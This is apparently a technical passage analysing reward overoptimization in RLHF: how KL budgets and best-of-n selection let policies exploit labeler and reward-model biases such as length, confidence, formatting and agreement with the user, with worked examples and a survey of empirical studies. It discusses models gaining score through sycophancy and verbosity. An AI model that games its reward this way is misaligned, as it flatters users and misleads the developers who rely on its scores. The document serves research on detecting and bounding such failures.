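The rule also works well for the yes-or-no feature if agreement alone decides the score. For the budgets that raise agreement from 30% to 40%, 60% and 100%, it predicts rises of 9.7, 28 and 71 percentage points. The actual rises are 10, 30 and 70.

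The shift in a feature grows with the square root of the KL budget, so the first nats have the most effect. For a normal feature that alone determines the score, the first nat shifts the mean by 1.41 standard deviations, the second adds 0.59 and the tenth adds 0.23. A quarter of any budget produces half of the shift. A developer who halves the budget to be cautious still gets 71% of the shift toward whatever the labelers overrate.

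Measurements from training fit this picture, at least for the score itself. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found a roughly linear relation between the score and the square root of the KL divergence during training. The paper gives much the same explanation as above, that the policy stayed close to its starting point for most of training. The paper also suggested that the line might be an upper limit, which Mroueh's theorem later confirmed for sub-Gaussian scores.

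The square root is only an upper limit on the gain in the score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the best possible gain is exactly λ times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the reference policy to the new policy and one in the opposite direction. The two divergences are nearly equal for small budgets, which gives the square-root rule, but for larger budgets they can differ a lot, and the best possible gain can fall well below the limit.

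### A length bias, worked through

Let v stand for everything good about an answer apart from its length, such as having the right number of days for the lentils. Labelers reward both, and their ratings are noisy:

$$\text{score} = v + \text{length} + \text{noise}.$$

Under the reference policy the three parts are independent and normal, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Readers, however, lose something by wading through extra words, so

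$$\text{true value} = v - c\times\text{length}.$$

Each standard deviation of length reduces the value to the reader by c points. Labelers add one point for it when they should subtract c, so the systematic bias is (1 + c) × length, with length measured in standard deviations.

Suppose we now draw sixteen drafts and keep the one with the highest score. The score has a variance of 3, so its standard deviation is 1.73. The best of sixteen normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is on average 3.06 points above the mean. The score's three parts, v, length and noise, have equal variance, so each rises by a third of that, or 1.02. If answer length has a standard deviation of 80 words, the selected answers are about 82 words longer than average.

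True value therefore changes by 1.02 × (1 − c). If c = 0.5, it rises by 0.51, and if c = 1.5, it falls by 0.51. As with answer C's credit for length, the developer cannot tell from the selection whether true value rose or fell.

Suppose the developer then pays 100 labelers to rate each draft and averages their ratings. The labelers share the taste for length, so averaging reduces only the noise, whose variance falls from 1 to 0.01. The score now has a standard deviation of 1.42. Best-of-16 raises v and length by 1.25 each, so true value rises by 0.62 when c = 0.5 and falls by 0.62 when c = 1.5.

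| Drafts | KL divergence, at most (bits) | Rise in v and in length, one labeler | Change in true value | Rise in v and in length, 100 labelers | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.59 | ±0.30 | 0.73 | ±0.36 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 1.02 | ±0.51 | 1.25 | ±0.62 |
| 64 | 4.58 | 1.35 | ±0.68 | 1.65 | ±0.83 |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 1.87 | ±0.94 | 2.29 | ±1.14 |

In both true-value columns, the plus sign applies at c = 0.5 and the minus sign at c = 1.5. Selecting from four drafts produces almost a third of the shift that selecting from a thousand does, with about a ninth of the bits.

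As in the lentil example, less noisy ratings lower Russo and Zou's upper bound on the overstatement, here from 2.35 points to 0.24, but the loss of true value at c = 1.5 grows by a fifth.

Noise was slowing the selection down. With one labeler, the answers themselves move about 1.1 nats from the reference policy, and with 100 labelers they move about 1.8 nats. The extra movement is split equally between better content and more words.

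Comparing the winners with fresh drafts would not expose the problem either if the same scores decide the comparison. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n beats a fresh draw from the reference policy in at most n/(n+1) of comparisons, which is 94% for sixteen drafts. The winner in this example reaches 94% on the score used to select it, whatever the value of c.

### Can a few bits exploit a bias fully?

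A bias toward a common yes-or-no feature takes few bits to exploit fully. If 30% of drafts agree with the user, 1.74 bits are enough to make every answer agree, after which the bias can't be exploited any further. If agreement outweighs everything else in the score, 99.7% of best-of-16 winners agree. Reaching that rate uses 1.70 of best-of-16's 2.65 bits, and the rest goes to choosing among the drafts that agree.

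The claim weakens when agreement is only one part of the score. Suppose labelers add one point for agreement, and the rest of the score is independent of agreement and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. Ideal training with a KL penalty then gives the following results.

| λ | Share of agreeing answers | Bits spent on agreement | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
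| 1 | 54% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.65 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 96% | 1.44 | 13.0 |

Most of the bits go toward other things that labelers reward, so pushing agreement to 96% takes nine times the minimum number of bits. At 3 bits, the share of agreeing answers has more than doubled, but the bias is still far from fully exploited. A developer who calculates only the minimum will overestimate how fast a moderate bias takes over.

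Length has no such end point, so training with more nats can always exploit the bias further. In the worked example, with the noise averaged away, ideal training needs 1 nat to raise length by one standard deviation, 4 nats for two and 9 nats for three. Half of each total goes to v. Each further step takes more nats than the one before, and if c is above 1, each step also does further harm. Real answers have a maximum length, so at some point a normal curve stops being a good description.

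"A few bits" is therefore a fair summary for exploiting a common feature substantially. "Fully" needs a yes-or-no feature that dominates the score.

### Wasted selection and harm

Selecting for a bias does not always make the answers worse. Suppose extra length neither helps nor hurts readers, so c = 0. Best-of-16 with one labeler still raises true value by 1.02 points, compared with 1.25 for a labeler with the same noise but no length bias. The answers improve less, and are longer than they need to be, because some of the selection goes toward length.

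At c = 0.5 the waste is much larger. A perfect score would raise true value by 1.97 points, and a labeler with ordinary noise but no bias would raise it by 1.47, but the labeler who favors length raises it by only 0.51.

For selection to do harm, the score must be negatively correlated with true value, or, when selection is strong, the weights must be. Since the score is true value plus bias plus noise, its covariance with true value is

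$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\text{true value},\,\text{bias}).$$

The first term is always positive, so the total is negative only if the bias favours bad answers strongly enough to outweigh it. This happens when each point of lost true value brings, on average, more than one point of undeserved credit. In the worked example the total is 1 − c, so c = 1 is the boundary between improvement and loss.

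The three lentil answers from earlier meet this condition. Their true values are 7, 6 and 5, and their scores with the credit for length are 8, 7.5 and 9. If the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, the covariance between score and true value is −0.33, so even very mild selection lowers quality. Training with λ = 2 uses only 0.07 bits, and the average true value falls from 6 to 5.81. A smaller budget would reduce the loss but could not turn it into a gain.

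Shapira and colleagues prove the corresponding result for unwanted features. If a feature's covariance with the score is positive when averaged over prompts, any sufficiently weak training makes the feature more common. For a yes-or-no feature on a single prompt, the covariance is positive when answers with the feature score higher on average than answers without it.

That comparison can mislead about strong selection, because the exponential weights depend increasingly on the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections usually score 0 and occasionally score much higher. If corrections score 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy agrees half the time, then agreement rises to 55% at λ = 2, with 0.14 bits of selection. At λ = 0.5, with 3 bits, agreement drops to 15% because the rare high-scoring corrections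 receive most of the weight.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose every correction scores 1, one agreeing answer in ten is charming enough to score 3, and the other agreeing answers score 0. Then 0.14 bits of selection reduces the share of answers endorsing the three-week-old lentils from 50% to 45%, but 3 bits raises it to 85%. A developer who checked at 0.14 bits would see the model becoming more honest.

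## What does the bound assume about the reference policy's errors?

The square-root cap on how much a quantity can shift under a KL budget also applies to the score's error, if that error has light tails. But calculating the cap requires facts about the labelers' errors on the reference policy's answers, and the labelers cannot supply those facts.

### The bound on the error

Let e be an answer's score minus its true value, so that e includes the offset, the bias and the noise. Let Δ be the amount by which the average of e under the new policy exceeds its average under the reference policy, and let K be the KL divergence between the two. (Where ratings are noisy, K covers each answer together with the rating it received.) The Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which Russo and Zou used for their theorem, works here too. Take the new policy as P, the reference policy as Q, and λ times the centered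 error as X:

$$\lambda\Delta-\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[\exp\bigl(\lambda(e-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e])\bigr)\bigr]\le K .$$

If e is sub-Gaussian with spread σ, the logarithm is at most λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ gives

$$\Delta\le \frac{K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive λ. The right side is smallest at λ = √(2K)/σ, and so

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

Mroueh's proof of the same bound for scores treats one prompt at a time and then averages over prompts, so a constant offset does not affect σ.

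True value is score minus error, so the bound also gives a floor under the improvement:

$$\text{gain in true value}\;\ge\;\text{gain in score}-\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

The developer can see the gain in score and calculate or estimate K, but σ depends on true values, which the developer does not have.

### The spread of the whole error

The σ in this bound measures how much the error, including bias, varies across the reference policy's different answers. The σ in Russo and Zou's theorem is easily confused with it, but measures the scatter between repeated ratings of the same answer.

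In the length example with 100 labelers per draft and c = 0.5, each standard deviation of length lowers a draft's value to the reader by half a point, but labelers raise its score by a whole point. If a second panel of 100 rated the same drafts, its averages would have a scatter of 0.1 points. For best-of-16, √(2K) is 1.92, so a developer who used this scatter as σ would calculate a bound of 0.19 points. The average error actually rises by 1.88 points. The error is 1.5 × length plus noise, so its spread is 1.50 and the correct bound is 2.88.

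| Length cost to readers, c | "Bound" from labeler scatter | Correct bound | Actual rise in error | Floor on the gain in true value | Actual change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 1.93 | 1.26 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 2.88 | 1.88 | −0.38 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 4.79 | 3.13 | −2.29 | −0.62 |

The score rises by 2.50 points in every row because c affects readers but not the ratings. The mistaken bound would therefore imply that true value rises by at least 2.31 points in every row, including the one where it falls.

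With the correct σ the floor is honest but often useless. When c = 0.5 selection does improve the answers, and the floor of −0.38 cannot show it. A smaller budget would not help. For ideal KL-penalised training on a normally distributed score, the gain in score is the spread of the scores times √(2K), so the floor becomes

$$(\sigma_{\text{score}}-\sigma)\sqrt{2K}.$$

The budget scales this number without changing its sign. The floor is above zero only if the errors vary less than the scores, which in this example means c is below 0.41. Selection starts to do harm only at c = 1, so between those values it helps even though the bound does not guarantee an improvement.

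The bound exceeds the actual rise because it allows for the worst case, in which the policy selects on the error alone. Here the score and the error have a correlation of 0.71, and best-of-16 also shifts the score slightly less than the best use of the same K would. A developer who knew the correlation could tighten the bound, but calculating the correlation requires true values as well as scores.

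### From proxy to gold

Mroueh also extends the bound from the proxy to the golden reward, the paper's term for the quantity the developer wants to maximise. For ideal KL-penalised training, the gain in golden reward is at most the gain in proxy reward minus an overestimation term. This term measures how much the proxy overrates the answers that training on the golden reward would have favoured, compared with how much it overrates the reference policy's answers. Mroueh then assumes that the term is at least a fixed multiple of a KL divergence, so that the overrating gets worse with distance from the reference policy. This gives a square-root ceiling minus a penalty, which Mroueh offers as the explanation for the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured.

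The explanation is reasonable, but it assumes the overrating it depends on. The result is only an upper limit on how good the outcome can be, and a developer worried about bias wants to know how bad it can be.

For best-of-n, Mroueh assumes instead that the proxy is within ε of the golden reward for every answer. The ceiling then rises with ε, because a less accurate proxy leaves more outcomes possible. A remark gives a matching lower limit if the reference policy's rewards also reach high values often enough. This lower limit includes a penalty of 2ε times a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any set of answers. For best-of-16 that distance is at most 0.78, so the loss from bias is at most 1.56ε.

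The lentil answers' credits for length, 1, 1.5 and 4, all lie within 1.5 points of 2.5, so ε is 1.5 once the offset is removed, and best-of-16 can lose at most 2.3 points to the bias. If the reference policy writes the three answers equally often, best-of-16 raises the average credit from 2.17 to 4, a loss of 1.8 points. This limit needs no assumption about tails, but it does require knowing the largest error in any answer the policy might write.

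### Light tails

If the error has heavy tails, no finite σ exists and the budget may not limit the error at all. *Catastrophic Goodhart* calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. It proves that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily small.

The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t for some constant c. The average goes up by about c or more, because a fraction c/t of the outcomes now have values above t. The KL cost is roughly

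$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(e>t)} .$$

For a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³. A policy that gives answers with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises the average error by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.15 nats. A policy that gives answers with errors above 100,000 one time in ten thousand raises the average just as much, with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same 10-point rise would require 50 nats.

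To see whether real reward models behave like this, the paper tested one based on Pythia 1.4B and another, Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by the chat model Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. A search for high-scoring strings found only very improbable ones. Using the best of them in 1% of answers would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

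These tests examine the score, but the bound requires the error to have light tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error would have to cancel against an equally heavy-tailed true value, and it calls such cancellation unusual.

The error can be very large even when the score is bounded. A rating scale that stops at 10 limits the score but not how bad an answer can be. If a fluent answer about lentils gives someone botulism, its true value on the same scale might be −1,000, and a rating of 8 would then have an error of 1,008. More generally, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) argue in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when the measure has no long tail, the upper tail of the error is essentially the lower tail of the goal. They call their discussion speculative, but it implies that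 clipping the reward, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* lists as a way to prevent the failure, protects against large errors only if there is also a limit on how low true value can go.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how hard one can safely select when errors follow a power law and are independent of the true value, which lies between 0 and 1. If the score and the true value have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14% (2.8 bits). Safely keeping the top 1% (6.6 bits) requires a correlation of 0.99995.

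### Answers the reference policy almost never writes

The bound requires the reference policy to give some probability to every answer the new policy uses, because otherwise K is infinite. Best-of-n always meets this condition, because it only returns drafts the reference policy wrote. A language model used as the reference policy normally meets it too, because it gives every next token at least a tiny probability.

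Rare errors are a separate problem because they can be large and still hard to detect. Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's answers contains a phrase that the reward model overrates by 50 points, and the reward model scores everything else correctly. The standard deviation of the error is then 0.05 points, and a developer who checks 10,000 reference answers against gold labels has a 99% chance of finding no error at all.

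A new policy that uses the phrase in 10% of its answers has a KL divergence of 1.06 nats from the reference policy, and its average error is 5 points higher. If the developer had used the standard deviation in the bound, it would have given a maximum increase of 0.07 points. The sub-Gaussian σ for this error is 9.5, nearly 200 times the standard deviation, because σ must account for answers that appear once in a million draws from the reference policy.

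The phrase would also become common quite suddenly as the KL penalty weakens. If all other answers score the same, the phrase appears in 2% of answers at λ = 5, 21% at λ = 4, and 95% at λ = 3. A reward model can thus have a very low test error on the reference policy's answers and still cause a large loss under a KL penalty. The test error is an average over answers the reference policy usually writes, and training can move the policy toward answers that the reference policy rarely writes.

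### Earlier rounds of selection

K measures the distance from whatever model the developer chose as the reference. If that model was selected by the same labelers, it already contains some of their bias, and the budget does not count that bias.

In the length example, suppose a developer trains in three rounds, each using the ideal KL-penalised solution with a budget of 2 nats and taking the previous round's model as its reference. Each round shifts the score by two of its standard deviations, so after three rounds the policy is six standard deviations, or 18 nats, from where it started. The recorded divergences are 2 nats per round, which add up to only 6.

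| Rounds of 2 nats | Sum of the recorded budgets (nats) | Distance from the first reference (nats) | Rise in average error at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 6.4 |

The bound allows a rise of up to 3.0 points in each round, so the last round's 3.0 is not a limit on the total bias in the final model.

Earlier selection can also make σ reassuringly small. Suppose 30% of the reference policy's answers agree with the user and labelers give one point for agreement. The credit for agreement then has a standard deviation of 0.46 points. Once selection has raised the share to 99.7%, the standard deviation is 0.05. The next round can add very little of this bias, but only because the model already agrees with the user almost every time.

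### The average error

The bound limits how much the error rises, so it supports claims about improvement over the reference policy. A claim about absolute quality, for example that the answers deserve 7 out of 10 on average, also needs the average error under the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\text{true value}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\text{score}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e]-\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

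The constant offset matters here, although it had no effect on the ranking, and so does the average bias. If the reference policy writes the three lentil answers equally often, the credit for length makes their scores 2.17 points too high on average before any selection. For the model that flatters 99.7% of users, this average includes nearly all of the one point of undeserved credit, which hardly affects σ.

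### When the error depends on true value

The KL bound does not require the error to be independent of true value, but results that guarantee continued improvement often do. For example, *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that weakening the KL penalty raises average true value without limit if the error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. The paper acknowledges that real errors probably violate independence. It suggests that this is why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, even though the reward models tested in *Catastrophic Goodhart* had light tails.

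Length bias violates independence whenever extra words make an answer worse for readers, because longer answers then have a higher error and a lower true value. In the length example with c = 0.5, the covariance between error and true value is −0.75.

A natural weaker condition is that the error averages zero at every level of true value, so that labelers overrate good answers no more than bad ones. This isn't enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in which true value is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for middling answers, those with true values between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Suppose we now keep only answers whose score exceeds a threshold. If every answer had the larger error, independently of its value, the survivors of a threshold of 10 would have an average true value of about 2, and higher thresholds would keep raising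 it. In the example nearly all the survivors are middling answers with a lucky error, so their average stays below 1 at any threshold. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but under its own assumptions the limit is 1, since among middling answers the better ones need less luck.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a worse case. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is thicker for worse answers. The probability density of a large error x falls roughly as x⁻⁵ for the best answers and closer to x⁻⁴ for very bad ones. As the threshold rises, the answers that pass it come increasingly from the very bad ones, and their average true value falls without limit. A developer who compared the mean and variance of the labelers' errors on good and bad answers would not detect the problem.

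Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop independence and work out two cases exactly. In one, true value and error are jointly normal with any covariance. If we keep only answers that score above a high threshold m, their average true value is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})+\mathrm{Cov}(\text{true value},\text{error})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})}\;m .$$

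They conclude that with light tails, true value keeps rising even under dependence. This result assumes that true value has a larger variance than the error, which guarantees that the numerator is positive.

The length example breaks this assumption for every c ≥ 0, because the variance of the error, (1 + c)² plus the noise, exceeds the variance of true value, 1 + c². The formula still holds, and with 100 labelers it predicts that raising the threshold by one point changes true value by (1 − c)/2.01 points. At c = 1.5, each extra point of threshold lowers true value by a quarter of a point, even though the example has no heavy tails. Light tails therefore do not protect against a bias that is large compared with the real differences between answers.

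In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where true value is small. Average true value starts at 1 and falls toward its minimum of 0 as the threshold rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because in this model a large error is stronger evidence of a bad answer when such errors are rarer. With the threshold at ten times the smallest possible error, average true value is about 0.01 for a power law with exponent 3 and about 0.001 with exponent 4.

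### A guarantee from correlation alone

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on true value that assumes only a positive correlation r between the score and true value over the reference policy's outputs, without requiring light tails or independence. They argue that people choose proxies because of this kind of correlation. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as drivers behave as human drivers usually do.

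Measure both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. The theorem is

$$\text{gain in true value}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\text{gain in score}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the new policy's average of π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1. KL divergence averages the log of the same ratio, so χ² charges far more for answers that the new policy has made much likelier.

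The proof standardises the score and true value, then subtracts r times true value from the score. The remainder is the part of the score that true value does not explain, and its variance under the reference policy is 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to another policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference policy. So the average of the unexplained part can rise by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and true value must account for the rest of the gain in score.

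Suppose the score and true value are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, and a developer uses ideal KL-penalised training. With a budget of k bits, χ² is 4ᵏ − 1, and true value rises by 0.8 times the gain in score.

| KL divergence (bits) | χ² | Guaranteed gain in true value | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 1.3 | 5.1 | −0.01 | 1.07 |
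| 2 | 15 | −0.82 | 1.33 |

The guarantee peaks at about half a bit of selection and runs out at about 1.3 bits. True value keeps rising past that point, so the end of the guarantee doesn't mean that selection has started to do harm. Because the theorem uses only r, it has to allow for errors much worse than normally distributed ones.

The guarantee lasts longer with best-of-n, because best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely. Its χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), according to Mroueh. With r = 0.8 and normal scores, the guaranteed gain stays positive up to 21 drafts, or 3 bits. With 16 drafts, the guaranteed gain is 0.19 standard deviations, while the actual gain is 1.41.

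Laidlaw and colleagues are frank about the limits. For every r between 0 and 1 they construct a case in which some policy improves both the score and true value, and yet the floor is never above zero. They also show that an agent acting over many steps needs a different kind of budget. The theorem measures divergence over all the situations and actions that a policy reaches. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, this is the same as the divergence between answers. For an agent, small changes in each action can add up to very different situations, and they prove that no penalty on the action choices alone can guarantee an improvement. (Their experiments, which compare several such penalties, bear on when a budget helps.)

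The theorem requires only a value for r, but that value is hard to obtain. Laidlaw and colleagues expect a reward model that predicts its labels well on the reference policy's answers to correlate well with true reward there. This follows if the labels reflect true value, but ratings alone cannot establish that they do, as the length example with two separate panels of 100 labelers shows.

| Length cost to readers, c | Correlation between the two panels | Correlation r with true value |
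|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.995 | −0.20 |

At c = 0.5, the guarantee ends after 0.15 bits and never exceeds 0.03 standard deviations. At c = 1 and above, the score does not meet the paper's definition of a proxy, so the theorem does not apply. A developer who took the 0.995 to be r would have calculated a lower bound of nearly the whole gain in score.

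## Which biases do labelers and reward models have?

We have so far assumed that labelers give extra credit for length, and recent experiments partly support this. When people compare an answer with a lengthened version of it, they mostly pick the shorter one, but many reward models score the longer one higher. There is stronger evidence that people overrate answers that agree with them.

### How to isolate a feature

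Long answers often contain more lists, more bold text and more useful content than short ones, so counting how often longer answers win does not measure a bias toward length. Researchers separate the effects of these features by editing answers or by regression.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, strengthen one feature of an answer, for example by making it longer, and then remove that feature again. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, keeps the side effects of rewriting roughly equal. They built 100 such pairs for each of five features, and three people chose the better answer in each pair by majority vote. Four reward models scored the same pairs, as did three *LLM judges*, which are large language models that developers ask directly which of two answers is better.

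Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, used regression. Their data are 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. They extended the Bradley-Terry model so that the log of the odds that answer A beats answer B is

$$\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f .$$

Each β measures the general appeal of the model that wrote the answer. Δ_f is the amount of feature f in answer A minus the amount in answer B, in standard deviations, and γ_f is the weight that voters appear to give that feature.

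### Length

People chose the lengthened version in 33.7% of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. The figure for people covers only 89 pairs, because the paper drops ties and three-way splits. The paper's agreement rate implies that the three raters were unanimous on only 14 of those pairs. But careless voting would move the 33.7% figure toward 50%, so it cannot explain why the figure is so low.

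Some reward models are instead biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems, where an answer can grow longer and stay correct. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, a correct answer drawn out to about 480 words, and a wrong answer of about 180 words. A reward model with no length bias would score the short and the long correct answers above the wrong one equally often. All five models showed a significant gap between these two rates. The oldest design did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but it usually picked the correct answer when that answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, scored the long correct answer lower than the short one, so a short wrong answer could outscore a long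 correct one.

In the French votes, an extra standard deviation of answer length goes with 8.3% higher odds of winning, after controlling for formatting, language and the model that wrote each answer. That would raise a 50% chance of winning to 52%. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven LLM judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena, another public voting site. All seven weighed text length differently from people, and the differences remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many features.

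According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Singhal and colleagues reported in 2024 that longer answers are over-represented among preferred answers in preference datasets. This is equally consistent with labelers liking length for its own sake and with labelers liking complete answers.

### Confidence

Fein and colleagues also tested hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer without changing its content. A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last.

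All five reward models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged. Some preference for directness is legitimate, since needless doubt makes a correct answer less useful. It becomes an error when a model scores a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one, which the test can detect because its answers are labeled right or wrong.

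The experiment involved no human raters. The reward models may have learned this bias from labelers who like confident answers, or from a dataset in which correct answers happened to be worded more directly.

### Agreement with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit community had judged to be at fault in a personal dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed that person's conduct or agreed with the community. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot built either to side with them or not to. Participants in all three experiments rated the quality of the affirming replies higher, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, or about 9 to 15%.

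One of the experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to the quality ratings, so the higher ratings seem to have come from the verdict itself. In another experiment, some readers were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was a person rated the identical text 0.64 points higher.

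People seem less easily flattered when they rate replies to someone else's opinion. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters did this and chose the more agreeable rewrite only about half the time. The rewrites were also milder, though, because they changed the wording to validate the user without reversing a verdict. Reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, while the LLM judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs. If the difference between users and outside raters is real, users' ratings of their own conversations probably contain more of this bias than paid labelers' ratings. Paid labelers still show some of it, since *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* recounts that Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that answers matching a user's views were more likely to win.

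People also choose agreeable systems when they can compare. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

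In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. On a five-point scale, users rated the version told to put accuracy first 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the version told to agree. They rated it 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the model without special instructions. A separate benchmark repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. After this pressure, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the model without instructions 59.6%, and the strongly agreeable version 8.7%. The instructions changed the manner of the replies as well as how often they agreed, so users may have marked the accuracy-first version down for being curt.

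The model without special instructions did as well with users as the two agreeable versions. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. Or users may stop rewarding extra agreement once a model agrees most of the time.

### Formatting

The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature raises an answer's odds of winning in the French votes, as Zilinskas and colleagues add controls.

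| Feature | Tested alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Most of the estimates shrink because the features occur together, so a feature's estimate when tested alone includes some of the others' effects. By the last column, lists no longer have a statistically significant effect. The last column uses slightly fewer votes, but this doesn't explain the shrinkage, since the figure for bold text with only formatting controls is 20.4% on the same votes. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller collection of 795 votes, lists have the largest coefficient, ahead of bold text and length, and headers have none. Regression seems to show that people like heavily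 formatted answers, but not which part of the formatting they like.

The effect of bold text also varies with the setting. With controls only for formatting, bold text raises the odds of winning by 30.1% when people vote after one exchange and by 7.4% when they vote after several. People decide for themselves whether to keep talking, so longer conversations may attract different users or questions. For questions about food and cooking, such as the lentil example, bold text raises the odds by 24.1%.

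Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched rewrites show a larger effect for structure, which in practice mostly means lists. Reward models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. Labelers also favored lists in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data that trained those models, choosing the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list.

### Jargon and vagueness

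People disliked jargon in the edited pairs, choosing the more technical version in 20.9% of them. The reward models scored that version higher in 47.5%, and this near-indifference is a bias relative to people's preferences. In the training sample, labelers had chosen the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer had any, perhaps because jargon there often came with expertise.

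A vague answer in this study mentions many aspects of a topic without saying much about any of them. Reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half. The human judges were three of the paper's authors, because most questions concerned research on language processing. They agreed with one another more than the paid raters did on any other feature, but they knew what the study was testing.

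Across the five features, a feature's presence correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and at −0.12 with people's choices. A gap between two overall shares, such as the 26 points for length, is better evidence of a systematic difference than disagreement on individual pairs. For agreeable wording, reward models and people chose the edited version at similar rates but still disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. Two coin flips would disagree half the time, so much of that disagreement could be noise.

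### Raters' passing states

The effect of raters' mood or fatigue on their ratings is still a hypothesis. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* offers predictions and a plan for testing them, but no measurements. Most public evidence of strain in this kind of work comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and little from ranking ordinary answers. Public preference datasets often include timestamps, but they rarely identify raters reliably and usually omit workload and breaks. So the size of the effect, if it exists, is unknown.

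### When a preference is partly right

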